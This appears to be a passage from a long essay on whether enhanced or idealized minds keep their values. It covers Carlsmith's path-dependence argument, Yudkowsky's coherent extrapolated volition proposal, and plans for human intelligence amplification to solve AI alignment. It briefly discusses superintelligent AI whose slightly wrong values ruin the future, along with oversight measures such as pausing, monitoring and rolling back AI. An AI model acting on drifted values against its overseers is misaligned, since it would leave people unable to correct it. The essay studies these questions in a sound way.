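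People soon used the new map to make virtual flies play video games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Mineault (2026) found that most of the demonstrations with available code did not run a full loop from the senses through the brain to movement. The map records how many connections join two neurons, but not their exact strength or how long a signal takes to cross. Mineault also explains that a fly's wiring determines much of what its brain does and is similar from fly to fly. Learning plays a much larger part in the cortex of mammals. One fly's map is therefore a fair guide to other flies, but a map of someone else's brain would reveal little about Ruth's brother or the chapel.

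A Stanford project aims to build a "digital twin" of the human brain. Scientists plan to spend five years collecting the data to train it, but it is not yet clear whether the project is feasible, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). A model trained on recordings could predict brain activity well and still be a simulation, like the model trained on a diary.

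The largest piece of human brain mapped in enough detail to show individual connections is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. Zanichelli and colleagues report that it contains some 16,000 neurons, and that people had fully checked 104 of them. A human brain has about 86 billion. Recent work on young zebrafish cost roughly $100 per neuron. At that price, a map of Ruth's brain would cost about $8.6 trillion, not including the cost of measuring how her neurons behave.

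## A human given a mind the size of a galaxy

In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagined meeting "galaxy Joe", a version of himself whose brain had grown to the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe shows him an ideal world full of tiny mirror-like machines, with intricate patterns of light bouncing between them. Together the machines compute something for which humans have no concept. Galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness, tries comparing it to abstract jazz, and admits that it probably isn't conscious. Carlsmith can create either this world or one in which happy puppies play in the grass. Galaxy Joe warns him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake.

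Carlsmith would agree with galaxy Joe after the same enhancement. Does that make galaxy Joe right about what Carlsmith should want now? The Ruth of 2600 had only lost interest in her brother, but a galaxy-sized Ruth could tell the nurse that the nurse too would prefer the mirrors if she understood them. Agar would advise the nurse to go by the values she already has. But many philosophers think present values don't settle the question, because people can be wrong about what they want.

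### What a better-informed self would want

On one popular view, you should value whatever an idealized version of you would value, someone who started from your mind but knew all the relevant facts and had thought everything through. People can then be wrong about what to value even if no values exist independently of people. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a man wants his new puppy to be happy and then learns that it is a simple robot without feelings. In another, a woman prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York, so she keeps paying to swap one holiday ticket for the next. If she noticed what she was doing, she would put the cities in a consistent order.

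The obvious way to idealize Ruth would be to raise her knowledge and intelligence and leave her values alone. This would work for a robot built to make paperclips if its programmers had written that goal in one place in its code, because they could make the robot smarter without changing the goal. But they wouldn't need to idealize the robot to find out what it valued, since they could read the code.

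Carlsmith assumes that a human brain has no separate place for values. Ruth's love for her brother, her sense of fairness and her beliefs about what dying people need are mixed together, and some of them conflict. She thinks every patient deserves the same care, but she would also move her brother to the front of the queue. Idealization is meant to resolve such conflicts, and on this view she should value whatever results. Engineers cannot hold her values fixed during the process because she has no settled list of values until it ends. They could protect one attitude, such as her love for her brother, but then they would be deciding which side of the conflict wins.

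### Sobel's case for informed desires

The philosopher David Enoch doubts that anyone who thinks desires create value has a reason to idealize them. People put a new battery in a slow watch because the correct time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the correct time, any reading would be right and nobody would need to repair the watch. Similarly, if things are good for Ruth because she wants them, improving her wants seems pointless unless there is an independent good for them to track.

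Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies that people can be wrong about what the thing they want is like. A woman longs to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they would make each other miserable. She wants the marriage she imagines, which is not the one she would get. If she knew what the real marriage would be like and still wanted it, her desire would be more truly for that marriage. Similarly, the organisers of a careful ice-cream test have people cleanse their palates and taste the flavours in varying orders. The organisers only want each taster to find out what the flavours are like. They don't need to know beforehand which flavour anyone prefers, or believe that one is objectively best.

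This seems a good answer to Enoch, and it explains why the nurse should want more information before a big decision. It less clearly supports galaxy Joe, who has learned what the mirrors are like but has also acquired concepts that no human brain could hold, and possibly new desires along with them. Sobel argues that an unfamiliar good need not be alien to a person, as long as her own motivations would respond to it once she understood it. The motivations that respond in galaxy Joe may no longer be Carlsmith's.

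Carlsmith raises the same doubt about other animals, asking what an ant would value if it knew everything. Perhaps someone could enlarge an ant's brain until it filled a galaxy, but it would be odd to let the resulting mind decide what is good for ants. Hardly anyone deciding whether to put down a sick dog would want to consult a godlike being that used to be a dog. If humans are different, defenders of idealization need to explain why.

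Full information may not fit into one mind. Sobel recalls his earlier objection that a person who has had many kisses can no longer find out what another would have been like as her first. Likewise, if Ruth knew first-hand both what it is like to spend a whole life in the chapel and what it is like to leave at nineteen, one memory would affect the other. Engineers might hide one life from her while she lived the other, but she would eventually have to remember both, and the one she recalled first might change how she judged the other.

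### Two books in two orders

Carlsmith's argument from path dependence starts here:

1. An idealized Ruth has taken in everything relevant.
2. She took it in by some particular route.
3. Different routes may produce different values, even when they cover the same material.
4. Nothing in the material shows which route was right.
5. So the question "What would Ruth value if she knew everything?" may have several answers.

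A small example shows how step 3 could be true. Suppose Ruth's concern for strangers is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. One book, a clever defence of looking after oneself, lowers any reader's concern by 0.3. Another, a relief worker's memoir, raises it by 0.3, but only in readers whose concern is already 0.4 or above, because everyone else finds it dull.

If Ruth reads the defence of selfishness first, she falls to 0.2, and the memoir then has no effect on her. If she reads the memoir first, she rises to 0.8, and the other book brings her back to 0.5. Both versions of Ruth have read everything, so no new information can bring them together, yet one cares about strangers more than twice as much as the other. Rereading the memoir won't change the colder Ruth either, since she is still below 0.4.

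The effect of the order depends on where the reader starts. The table adds two other people to show this.

| Concern for strangers at the start | After reading the defence of selfishness first | After reading the memoir first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Order matters for everyone who starts at 0.4 or above, except at exactly 0.7. Above 0.7, the memoir loses part of its effect if it comes first, because the scale stops at 1. Each of the two people added to the table ends at the same point whichever book comes first, but their reading widens the gap between them from 0.4 to 0.7. If their upbringings caused the original gap, reflection has enlarged an effect of childhood that one might have expected it to shrink.

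Ruth could try to avoid the problem by testing each order in a separate copy of herself and averaging the results. The average is 0.35, a level of concern that neither copy has reached, and using it requires a decision to count the two orders equally. With 20 books there are about 2.4 quintillion orders, and some, such as reading a sequel before the original, seem less sensible than others.

The example proves only that order effects are possible. A single book probably changes a real adult less than it does in the example. Kiley and Vaisey found that adults' answers to survey questions mostly drift back to a personal baseline within a few years. But in a mind that absorbs every book ever written, early changes have far more opportunities to alter the effects of later ones. A mind without a settled baseline, such as a child's or one that enhancement has just unsettled, would also be more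 susceptible to order effects.

### Who chooses the path

If the route matters, somebody has to say which route counts. Carlsmith considers three ways of choosing it, and finds a problem with each.

#### A privileged procedure

Perhaps one procedure is correct for everybody, whatever they think of it. Full information is the best candidate, since a fully informed person has nothing left to learn from the world. But the two books show that it may not be enough, so philosophers often add requirements such as a vivid imagination, empathy or calm. Each addition brings in a value judgement, such as that Ruth should decide in a calm hour rather than a passionate one. Scientists prefer simple theories partly because such theories have often turned out to be true, but if there are no moral truths, that record gives Ruth no reason to prefer a simple morality.

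A correct procedure would presumably at least exclude brainwashing. One test is whether a method of persuasion would have worked whatever belief it was used to instil. A hypnotist who could make Ruth believe anything fails this test. Growing up in a family also fails it, because Ruth would have loved a different harbour if she had been born beside it, and a different brother if her parents had had one. A rule strict enough to remove the beliefs a hypnotist instilled might therefore also remove the attachments the nurse most wants to keep.

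The test also lets some worrying cases through. Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns altruists into egoists. It persuades them through its content, without false statements or errors of logic, and afterwards they believe it opened their eyes. Whether Ruth ends up an egoist could depend on whether her idealization includes this novel, and she cannot resolve the matter by asking people who have read it.

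Even the setting in which someone reflects may affect the result. Thought experiments about idealization usually give people unlimited time and no emergencies. A reader of Carlsmith's essay pointed out that many people form their moral commitments in response to urgent needs, and that someone who reflects while the world is paused might care more about designing a good future than about relieving present suffering. Ruth learned what she values on a ward where patients couldn't wait until morning. She would learn different things from a thousand quiet years in a library, and it is hard to call either setting neutral.

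#### Her present attitudes

Ruth could instead choose the procedure herself, using whatever methods of reflection she now trusts, which fits the idea that her values should come from her. But she may be as undecided about methods as she is about values, and Carlsmith suspects that many people's choice would vary with the weather or the books they had read lately.

It also gives her opinions about reflection too much power over everything else she cares about. Suppose she believes that people should follow consistent principles, and then finds that consistency would require her to treat her brother like any stranger. She might reasonably conclude that consistency matters less than she had thought, but she can't do that if her present opinions about reflection are beyond question.

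People can also choose terrible procedures. At twelve, Ruth might have let the chapel's elders choose her books. An adult wants to object that she wouldn't have done this if she had known more, but that objection relies on her idealized attitudes.

#### Her idealized attitudes

But to use the procedure her idealized self would choose, Ruth first needs to know which idealized self to consult. Carlsmith compares this advice to telling people who disagree about voting systems to use the one the best voting system would elect. Requiring only that the finished Ruth approve of the procedure that made her would rule out very few procedures, because a brainwashed Ruth could approve of her brainwashing.

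She could add checks, such as having ten copies of herself spend a thousand years on each step before approving it. But she could also ask for a hundred copies and a million years, or for more copies to check the checkers, and no number seems like the right one to stop at.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2004) avoids the circle by ordering the improvements. Ruth can start by asking what she would mean by "wisdom" if she knew more facts and thought faster, because neither improvement depends on a definition of wisdom, as becoming wiser would. Her answer then defines the next improvement, and she can repeat the process until her answers stop changing.

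This starts the process, but two slightly different starting definitions might lead to two different stable answers, each good by its own standards. Yudkowsky accepts this and doesn't mind much, as long as every such outcome is good to live in. He says a bird chirping outside the programmers' window might affect humanity's whole future. This attitude is reasonable for small differences between good outcomes, but it doesn't help someone choosing between mirrors and puppies.

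Carlsmith concludes that no idealized self has final authority. Ruth can treat her possible later selves as advisers, trusting those she can follow more than those she can't. One of Carlsmith's friends was upset to think that his idealized self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter novels. Carlsmith answers that the friend could reject that self's values. On this view, Ruth partly creates her values by choosing, for example through aspiration, and calculation can't replace those choices. The reader who raised the point about emergencies added that a student with few convictions has little to lose by deferring to a wiser self, while the nurse, whose convictions are more settled, might lose her brother.

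### When the extrapolations disagree

Yudkowsky's paper is a proposal for what a superintelligent AI should do on humanity's behalf. The AI would model what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, "were more the people we wished we were", and had developed further together. It would then act on wishes that most of them turned out to share. Yudkowsky uses three measures to describe how such a prediction can go wrong:

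- *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is. Ruth's concern for strangers has spread if it ends at 0.2 in half of the predictions and 0.5 in the other half.
- *Muddle* is self-contradiction. A man who won't want a banana if he gets one, and will complain if he doesn't, is muddled about bananas.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. Galaxy Joe's mirrors are at a very long distance.

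When people's futures depend on decisions they haven't made yet, the AI should keep their options open and wait. If the predictions are too chaotic to use, it should shut down safely instead of guessing.

The paper also suggests giving more weight to distant selves when they say "don't" than when they say "do". Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could grasp. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. He had doubts about building such weights in from the start, but the idea is a sensible way to treat advice one can't understand. It fails in galaxy Joe's case because there are only two worlds to choose from, so "don't make the puppies" and "make the mirrors" are the same advice.

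Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky's later account of the proposal, uses pizza toppings to explain how the AI should handle disagreement. Nearly everyone would still object to being turned into paperclips after learning more, so the AI should prevent that. People would probably still disagree about pizza toppings, so the AI should leave those alone. Ruth's love for her brother is like a preference about toppings because almost nobody else shares it. The AI would not promote that love for its own sake, but she could keep it if people agreed that everyone should be free to love whom they like.

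More serious disagreements are harder to tolerate. Yudkowsky worries that perhaps only 20% of people would care about kindness after full reflection. The other 80% might permit anyone to create conscious beings and torture them, as long as no existing person suffered. One safeguard would be a "Last Judge", a person who would see the predicted outcome and could only approve or stop it. But the judge would hold the values of their own time, and Yudkowsky notes that even most American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from the interracial marriages of 2000.

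A small minority could also do great damage under a bad bargaining procedure. In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky accepts Thomas Cederborg's objection to a procedure that chooses a dictator by lottery if negotiations fail. Suppose 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else, the other 99% would create a heaven worth 1, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. For the majority, the lottery has an expected value of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01. They would be slightly better off with nothing, so the 1% could demand all the resources in exchange for not creating hell.

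### Three forecasts

How often such disagreements would arise depends on whether enhanced minds converge. The table sets out three forecasts and what each implies for Ruth.

| Forecast | Minds that end up agreeing | Traces of Ruth's past |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minds converge on moral truths | Any sufficiently capable mind, including an alien's | None in her general principles |
| Minds converge because humans are alike | Minds that began as human | Built-in human drives last, while the effects of her own upbringing fade |
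| Minds stay apart | Few, or only those with similar histories | Her attachments and the order of her experiences may leave lasting marks |

The first forecast resembles the fading process, but Ruth's love for her brother might still survive. It could be morally true that everyone should care especially for their own family. All capable minds would then accept the same principle, and Ruth's history would determine which people she should especially care for.

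The main argument against this forecast is that experience corrects false beliefs but not values. If Ruth miscalculates a dose, her patient gets worse. But she could care about nobody except her brother and still predict everything correctly. In 2004 Yudkowsky allowed that there might be a moral argument every open-minded person would have to accept, but he didn't expect to find one. Even if all minds did agree, that alone wouldn't prove they had found the truth. Carlsmith points out that an idea might take over every mind that learned enough to encounter it and still be wrong.

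A more modest reason to expect convergence is that humans are already alike. They share most of their genes, the same basic emotions and an infancy spent depending on others. In the discussion of *CEV*, an online post about the tension between making wishes coherent and extrapolating them, one participant concludes that people are much more alike when reality constrains them than when their imaginations run free. Another replies that living in a society makes people *behave* alike without necessarily giving them the same values. If so, enhancement could expose differences that ordinary life had hidden, because a posthuman would depend less on neighbours and employers.

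This forecast also assumes that some traces of the human mind last. Ruth's human drives can lead her to agree with other former humans only if her galaxy-sized mind still has those drives or the values they gave her. Centuries earlier, she could have spent an afternoon removing her fear of being alone. If people removed different drives, they could lose the common ground that was supposed to lead them to agree.

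The third forecast doesn't guarantee that Ruth's past would last. Suppose engineers make a hundred copies of Ruth and a hundred copies of a stranger, and enhance each copy by a slightly different route. If all the Ruths end up valuing much the same things, and all the strangers agree on something else, then who they were at the start made the difference. If the copies within both groups end up with widely different values, the accidents of enhancement decided the outcome. The final minds would then differ enormously, but nobody could trace their differences to the harbour or the chapel.

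Carlsmith's best guess is that small variations on one person would often lead to the same values after reflection. If differences between people also lasted, that would be the strongest case for thinking that an enhanced mind keeps traces of a particular childhood. Human studies provide only weak evidence about this guess. The British study of bright children, for example, could not separate the effects of intelligence from those of their surroundings.

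### Whether small differences would matter

Two people could also disagree slightly after reflection and still be delighted with each other's ideal worlds. Yudkowsky and others have argued that a superintelligent AI with slightly wrong values would create a future that is worthless to humans. In a 2024 essay, Carlsmith asks why, if that argument is sound, it doesn't also apply between humans.

The reasoning is that two similar standards tend to agree only in familiar situations. The writer Scott Alexander, whom Carlsmith quotes, compares moral theories to train lines around San Francisco. Several lines share a track as far as West Oakland, so a passenger going no farther can take any of them. After that, the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, far away in the opposite direction. Most moral theories likewise agree that people should give to charity and not steal from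 the poor. But with enough power to rearrange the universe, someone who wanted to maximize happiness would fill it with bliss, while someone who cared only about preventing suffering might prefer it empty.

Suppose Ruth thinks a good life needs both pleasure and the company of real people, while the stranger thinks only pleasure matters and would be content with simulated friends. Today both would recommend visiting friends, since that is how people usually enjoy themselves. But if each had 100 units of resources to divide between pleasure and real company, the stranger would spend all 100 on pleasure. If Ruth judges a world by multiplying the two amounts, her best division scores 50 × 50, or 2,500, and the stranger's scores 100 × 0, or 0. If she adds them instead, the stranger's world scores 100, as high as any other. A small difference in values can therefore be disastrous or harmless,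 depending on how a person's values combine. Carlsmith makes the related point that the argument needs a much fuller account of when two standards stop agreeing.

The example of simulated company resembles a real disagreement. Yudkowsky has argued that a future without contact with reality, or one that endlessly repeated a single perfect experience, would lose nearly all its value. Carlsmith has friends who would welcome such futures. Even people who agree that only pleasure matters might disagree, on reflection, about which state of mind is the most pleasant. Similar values can also produce conflict, as when two nurses each want the last hospital bed for their own brother.

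The usual worry about AI is that a messy mind will tidy up its values in unpredictable ways as it reflects. Human minds are messy too, and people also resolve their inner conflicts in ways that depend on small details. Carlsmith grants that humans start much closer to one another than to an AI, but says nobody has shown they start close enough. Carlsmith calls the hypothesis that most humans would converge "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended".

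Taken to its limit, the argument would imply that no one should trust anyone else with great power, or even her own future self. Reading a book or falling in love can change what someone cares about. If any such change is enough to ruin the future, Ruth, the nurse, cannot safely entrust that future even to herself a year from now.

Neither Carlsmith nor Yudkowsky endorses this conclusion. One reader of the essay objected that the conclusion would make population growth a disaster, since every new person has slightly different values. Yet few people think they would be better off in a world of 800 million than in one of 8 billion. Another reader answered that Carlsmith's argument concerns minds powerful enough to reshape everything, whereas ordinary people have to live together and agree about a great deal, such as keeping oxygen in the atmosphere.

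A different reply was that values need a share of the future but not control of it. Suppose everyone wants plenty of food for themselves and cares about nobody else. Each person would be a terrible dictator for everyone else, but they could all support a system that fed everybody. This works well for wants that a modest amount of resources can satisfy, but badly for values that no amount can satisfy.

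Another reader pointed out that a person's values can include concern for what other people want. If Ruth wants her brother to have the life *he* would choose, a more powerful Ruth will pursue his wishes more effectively, and her ideal future cannot drift far from his. This seems the most promising reason to expect humans to treat one another better than the argument implies. But the same reader noted that this concern might not survive reflection in everyone, so it matters a great deal to Ruth's brother whether her love for him lasts through the enhancement.

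Several readers doubted that even their present selves would be safe with unlimited power, because power corrupts and people reflect best among equals who can contradict them. Another suggested that people's moral theories are mostly rationalizations. A utilitarian who gained real power might drop the theory once it clashed with ordinary human instincts, so comparing theories would exaggerate how much people would end up disagreeing. This is plausible for someone who keeps those instincts, but an enhanced mind could also edit them to fit the theory.

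Carlsmith thinks that a great many humans would create futures far better than one full of paperclips, and warns against dwelling on what each person would do as an all-powerful ruler. People with different values have lived together partly through shared norms, and partly because laws, rivals and limited strength prevented anyone from imposing a complete vision on the rest. A galaxy-sized Ruth with equally powerful neighbours would have to bargain with them, whatever she had come to value. But Carlsmith adds that dividing power among many minds does not protect the powerless if all of those minds are indifferent to them.

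## People made more intelligent in order to handle AI

Some people who expect advanced AI to end in disaster want to stop its development and make humans more intelligent in the meantime. The smarter humans would then solve the alignment problem, the problem of building an AI whose aims people can live with. Supporters call the plan human intelligence amplification. Its safety depends on the values of the enhanced people, because it would give a small number of them great influence over everyone else.

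Yudkowsky is the best-known supporter of making people more intelligent in order to handle AI. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a page on the website of the 2025 book he wrote with Nate Soares, argues that humans might be a better starting point than a new kind of mind because they come "pre-aligned", in the sense that they share basic motivations and can usually follow each other's reasoning. People also have some chance of telling who is kind and who is somewhat sociopathic. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that researchers one or two steps beyond Einstein would recognise their own blind spots and get a theory of alignment right the first time. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, they say that trying to enhance people enough to compete with superintelligent machines is doomed, and that enhancement is no substitute for halting AI research.

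Bostrom described the general strategy in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Engineers would start with a system whose motives are already acceptable and make it more intelligent, instead of designing a new mind's motives from scratch. *Biological superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the bolder claim that enhanced humans would avoid the alignment problem entirely.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes online as TsviBT and works on ways to enhance people, relies less on the idea that humans start with good values. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), he asks whether making people less intelligent would reduce the danger from AI, and thinks it clearly wouldn't. Since today's level of intelligence is unlikely to be exactly the best one, he thinks more would probably help. He also argues that good outcomes require more new ideas than bad outcomes do, because it is easier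 to wreck things than to make them work. But more ideas would help only if the people who had them mostly wanted good outcomes.

The plan needs fewer of Ruth's traces to last than she would want. An enhanced Ruth could forget the harbour and lose interest in her brother, as long as she still cared whether strangers lived or died. Her values would also need to last for only a few decades of research. The increase in intelligence is smaller too, though it would still put her far beyond anyone alive. Benson-Tilsen (2024), in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, aims for many people to have intelligence seven standard deviations above average. That is an IQ of 205 on the usual scale, which about one person in a trillion would have by chance.

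### The history each route leaves

An enhanced person could have grown up with the enhanced brain or acquired it as an adult. The table compares the main routes, with Benson-Tilsen's estimates of the gain.

| Route | History of the resulting mind | Possible gain | Where its values could go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selecting or editing an embryo | A human childhood, lived with the enhanced brain | About 50 IQ points with existing genetic data | As they first form |
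| Editing genes in an adult's brain | An ordinary childhood and settled adult values | At most 30 to 45 points | When the edits alter moods or drives, or make old learning changeable |
| Joining an adult's brain to electronics | The same, plus a new part that had no childhood | Unknown | When the new part starts to influence the old ones |

If doctors had chosen Ruth's niece as an embryo for her expected intelligence, they would have used a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. Existing scores explain about 12% of the variation in IQ, so their correlation with IQ is the square root of 0.12, or about 0.35. An embryo whose score is 10 standard deviations above average has an expected IQ about 3.5 standard deviations above average. Benson-Tilsen rounds this down to 3.3, or 50 points, which is less than half of his goal. The calculation assumes that the effects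 keep adding up far outside the range where anyone has measured them.

The niece would have no earlier values to lose, so her values could not drift in the strict sense. She would have a body, a family and the usual human drives, but she might learn different things from her childhood than another girl would, as the patients whose brains were injured in infancy did. *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), Benson-Tilsen's collection of arguments against his own position, suggests that society might be worse at teaching ethics to such people, finding them friends who understand them, and noticing when they lie. Parents willing to use a controversial technology might also be unusually overconfident, or keen to recruit their children to a cause.

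The neuroscientist Beren Millidge (2025) adds in *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* that children often learn the opposite of what adults try to teach them. One example is a listener who recognises a lesson as propaganda. Ruth's chapel taught her to distrust religious authority in much this way. A girl who could see through her teachers at six might reject their good lessons along with the bad ones.

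An adult would already have settled values before the procedure. Benson-Tilsen expects gene editing to do less for her because many of the relevant genes are no longer active, some cells would not receive the edits, and the periods in which a brain learns certain things most easily have passed. These limits would also partly protect her values. He lists restoring childlike learning as another possible treatment, which would remove some of that protection. Another option is to transplant more than 100 million new neurons. They would make up only about 0.1% of the brain's neurons, but nobody knows what they would learn from the neurons around them.

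Benson-Tilsen doubts that connecting a brain to a computer would greatly improve creative thinking, because programmers don't know what the computer should do with the signals. He is more hopeful about using electronics to connect distant parts of one brain, or two people's brains, since neurons already know how to make use of one another. (If surgeons connected Ruth to a colleague, the two women might each acquire some of the other's concerns, and it could be hard to say whose values had drifted.)

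Benson-Tilsen considers the risk of value drift much higher for emulation than for any of these routes. The structures beneath the cortex especially influence what people value, and they vary more in their physical make-up, so they would be harder to model. Engineers would fill gaps in the model with whatever worked, not with anything a human childhood had shaped. The other routes have the advantage of starting from a working human brain. This makes human values likely at the beginning, but it is a weaker guide to what happens to them as the changes accumulate.

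### What is available in 2026

As of December 2026, no clinic can make anyone far more intelligent than the smartest people alive. Companies screen embryos for parents who want to reduce their children's risk of disease, but choosing among a handful of embryos gives far less than 10 standard deviations of selection.

Stronger selection would probably require making eggs and sperm from ordinary cells. Millidge wrote in November 2025 that scientists had done this in mice but not in humans, and could not yet reliably edit many genes at once. Benson-Tilsen thinks the main bottleneck is the chemical marks that control which genes are active. An embryo made from edited cells needs the right marks to develop normally, and nobody fully understands how to produce them.

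Electronic methods are similarly far from ready. In 2024 Benson-Tilsen estimated that brain implants could make fewer than 10,000 connections, and that a major effect on problem-solving would probably take more than a million. Electrodes also killed more neurons than they recorded from, so surgeons could not safely insert a hundred times as many.

One participant in the discussion of Benson-Tilsen's counterarguments guessed that $200 million to $1 billion might make strong embryo enhancement possible within 5 or 10 years. Even then, a child born in 2032 would not turn 20 until 2052. Millidge expects large-scale use to take 15 to 30 years and the whole process, including the children's growing up, to take 40 to 50 years or more. Because of this delay, advocates of the plan usually also call for a halt to AI. The delay also means that a mistake in the first children's values might not show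 until they were adults, when the next group had already been born.

### Parts that evolved to work together

The oldest objection to enhancing the brain is that evolution would already have done it if it were easy. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Algernon's Law*, named the idea after the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*. He argued that any simple change that greatly increases human intelligence must have hindered reproduction in some way in the conditions where humans evolved.

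Yudkowsky never meant the rule to be absolute. Food is now plentiful, so a brain that burns more energy is only a small disadvantage, and surgeons can deliver a baby whose head is too large for the birth canal. People may also accept enhancements that natural selection would have removed because they reduce reproduction. But some of the drawbacks could be changes in values. For example, a mutation that made people brilliant but uninterested in their children would have died out, and an engineer who rediscovered it might notice only the gain in intelligence.

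The same page includes a proposal that works entirely by changing emotion. Yudkowsky guessed that particular emotions evolved to call up particular abilities, such as frustration for designing a better tool and despair for working out why something keeps failing. Stimulating one emotion from childhood might then lead the brain to devote more neurons to the matching ability, at the expense of others. If this worked on Ruth's niece, she might become a superb designer who had spent her life frustrated, and that would probably affect what she cared about.

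In 2009 Yudkowsky argued more broadly that changing one part of the brain can disrupt others, because each part evolved to work with the others as they are. His main example was Williams syndrome, which results from a missing stretch of chromosome 7. Children with the condition are extremely sociable and lack the normal fear of strangers. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon suggested that the frontal lobes are largely spared while the back of the cortex is smaller than usual, so frontal signals, including some social emotions, override others more often than they should. If Deacon is right, surgeons who enlarged Ruth's frontal lobes to help her plan could also change whom she trusted.

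Yudkowsky added that the risk grows with each change, because the brain moves further from the conditions its parts evolved for. As an invented example, suppose that each of 20 changes has a 95% chance of doing no harm. The chance that all 20 are harmless is then 0.95 to the power 20, or 36%. If the chance for each change instead starts at 95% and falls by one percentage point every time, the chance that all 20 are harmless is only 4%. If the risk does grow like this, success with the first few enhancements would not be strong evidence about the twentieth. He also warned that some kinds of madness might take time to appear, and that a person's goals could shift too gradually for her to notice.

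People who discussed the argument online replied that evolved systems are partly modular. Surgeons can transplant a kidney even though evolution never prepared the body for it, and the brain can often reassign tasks after an injury. A brain given small additions, with years to adjust to each, might cope in the same way. This is a good reply to the claim that almost any change would be disastrous, but it is weaker on values. Recovery from injury usually means regaining an ability, and a brain could adapt well to new tissue while its owner came to want different things.

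How much modularity helps depends on where the brain stores its values. If the structures below the cortex supply most of Ruth's drives, engineers might leave those structures alone and improve only the cortex. But she had to learn whom she should protect and what counts as cruelty, and that learning is probably spread through the parts the engineers would be improving.

The embryo route has some further protection, because doctors would choose variants that healthy people already carry. Each variant has worked in many different brains, though nobody has had all the chosen ones together. This may be part of why Benson-Tilsen wants to stop at seven standard deviations. He thinks going further would add risk and is unnecessary.

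In 2009 Yudkowsky thought that trying to enhance humans instead of building AI would be a "desperate race against madness". He now recommends enhancement because he considers AI even more dangerous. Even if he is right about that, his old argument against enhancement could still be entirely correct.

### Better introspection

*Aligning Superintelligent Humans* (2026) takes a more hopeful view of adults who join their brains to computers. It argues that values become more stable as people get better at introspection, or observing and understanding their own thinking. Someone who knows how her brain produces a desire can notice the desire changing and do something about it. Most people never try to do this, and few who try know much neuroscience. An enhancement that improved both intelligence and introspection might therefore make a person's values steadier.

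The essay proposes a device with software that learns alongside the brain. The software would repeatedly translate its signals back into patterns of brain activity, so that the person could sense what it was doing much as she senses her own thoughts. Nobody has built this, and the author admits to having no good answer yet for which algorithm would greatly improve thinking without damaging introspection.

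The essay also uses "value stability" in a special sense, to mean a person's tendency to use her power once, to remove the danger from AI and give humanity a long time to reflect, while interfering as little as possible with human culture. Ruth could meet this standard after losing most of what she now loves, and she might fail it even if her love for her brother never wavered, by using her power to make him king.

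Some of the dangers the author considers would limit themselves. In one old case, a woman whose brain electrode gave her erotic pleasure pressed its button until she neglected everything else. An enhanced person in that state would be unable to take over the world. A gradual loss of sympathy for outsiders would be more worrying, because it would leave the person's abilities intact. The author would look for volunteers with long careers of helping others, interview their friends and relatives, and enhance several people together so that no mind developed in isolation.

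Better introspection would help Ruth most with changes she already opposed. If she noticed that she was becoming colder, and it still bothered her, she could ask the engineers to stop. But she might notice the change and approve of it, as adults approve of having outgrown their toys. Greater intelligence could also make her better at finding good reasons for her new values, whatever had caused them.

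One reader replied that general kindness might not be enough. Without a specific commitment to the people who now exist, a kind mind could come to care about the welfare of all possible beings and conclude that it should use the matter in existing people's bodies to make happier beings. The reader would therefore look for people who had made great sacrifices to keep promises without expecting a reward. The author answered that a mind whose kindness had grown with its intelligence would probably not kill people, since killing them is not kind, but agreed that commitment mattered. The author felt confident only of Yudkowsky's commitment.

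If the reader is right, the plan needs more from Ruth's past than it first seemed to. An enhanced mind can redirect a general concern for strangers to whatever beings it finds most deserving, but it can't redirect her love for her brother, because no happier being could take his place. Such attachments might help keep Ruth's enhanced mind concerned with the people who are actually alive, though they could also make it unfair to everyone outside her family.

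The same reader advised that a mind trying to improve itself safely should change small parts one at a time rather than build a new mind from scratch. It should keep an earlier version of itself that can judge and undo each change, and stay honest with that version about what it has become. The reader doubted that any fixed formula would work, and thought that some version of the mind must be able to revise the checks or they would become a formality.

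This is easier for a program than for a nurse like Ruth, because doctors cannot keep a copy of her from before the operation. They could switch an implant off and ask her, as the Dutch doctors did with their manic patient, but that would work only if her brain had not already adapted to the device. Otherwise they could enhance a group of friends one at a time and have those not yet enhanced judge those who have been.

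The age of the judging version also matters. If each version approves any change that preserves 98% of its values, and the losses compound, 50 approved changes can leave as little as 36% of the original values. The original version would notice this loss but might not understand the mind it was judging. The reader's compromise was to have a much older version advise a more recent one.

No experiment has tested whether better introspection makes values more stable, or whether an earlier self could catch a harmful change.

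### Why an AI's values would not last as well

If Ruth would keep her concern for strangers after gaining 100 IQ points, it is natural to ask why an AI with the same concern would lose it after an equally large gain. If both kinds of mind would keep their values, that is no reason to prefer enhanced humans.

Millidge thinks the comparison favours AI. Developers know how an AI learns and what data it learned from. They can pause it, copy it, monitor some of its reasoning, return it to an earlier state, and repeat an experiment without waiting 20 years. Nobody could do these things to Ruth's niece. Developers also have to get only one set of values right, which they can then copy, whereas every enhanced child would be different. Millidge concludes that people who cannot align AI have no hope of aligning enhanced humans, although he grants that present control over AI is probably far from sufficient.

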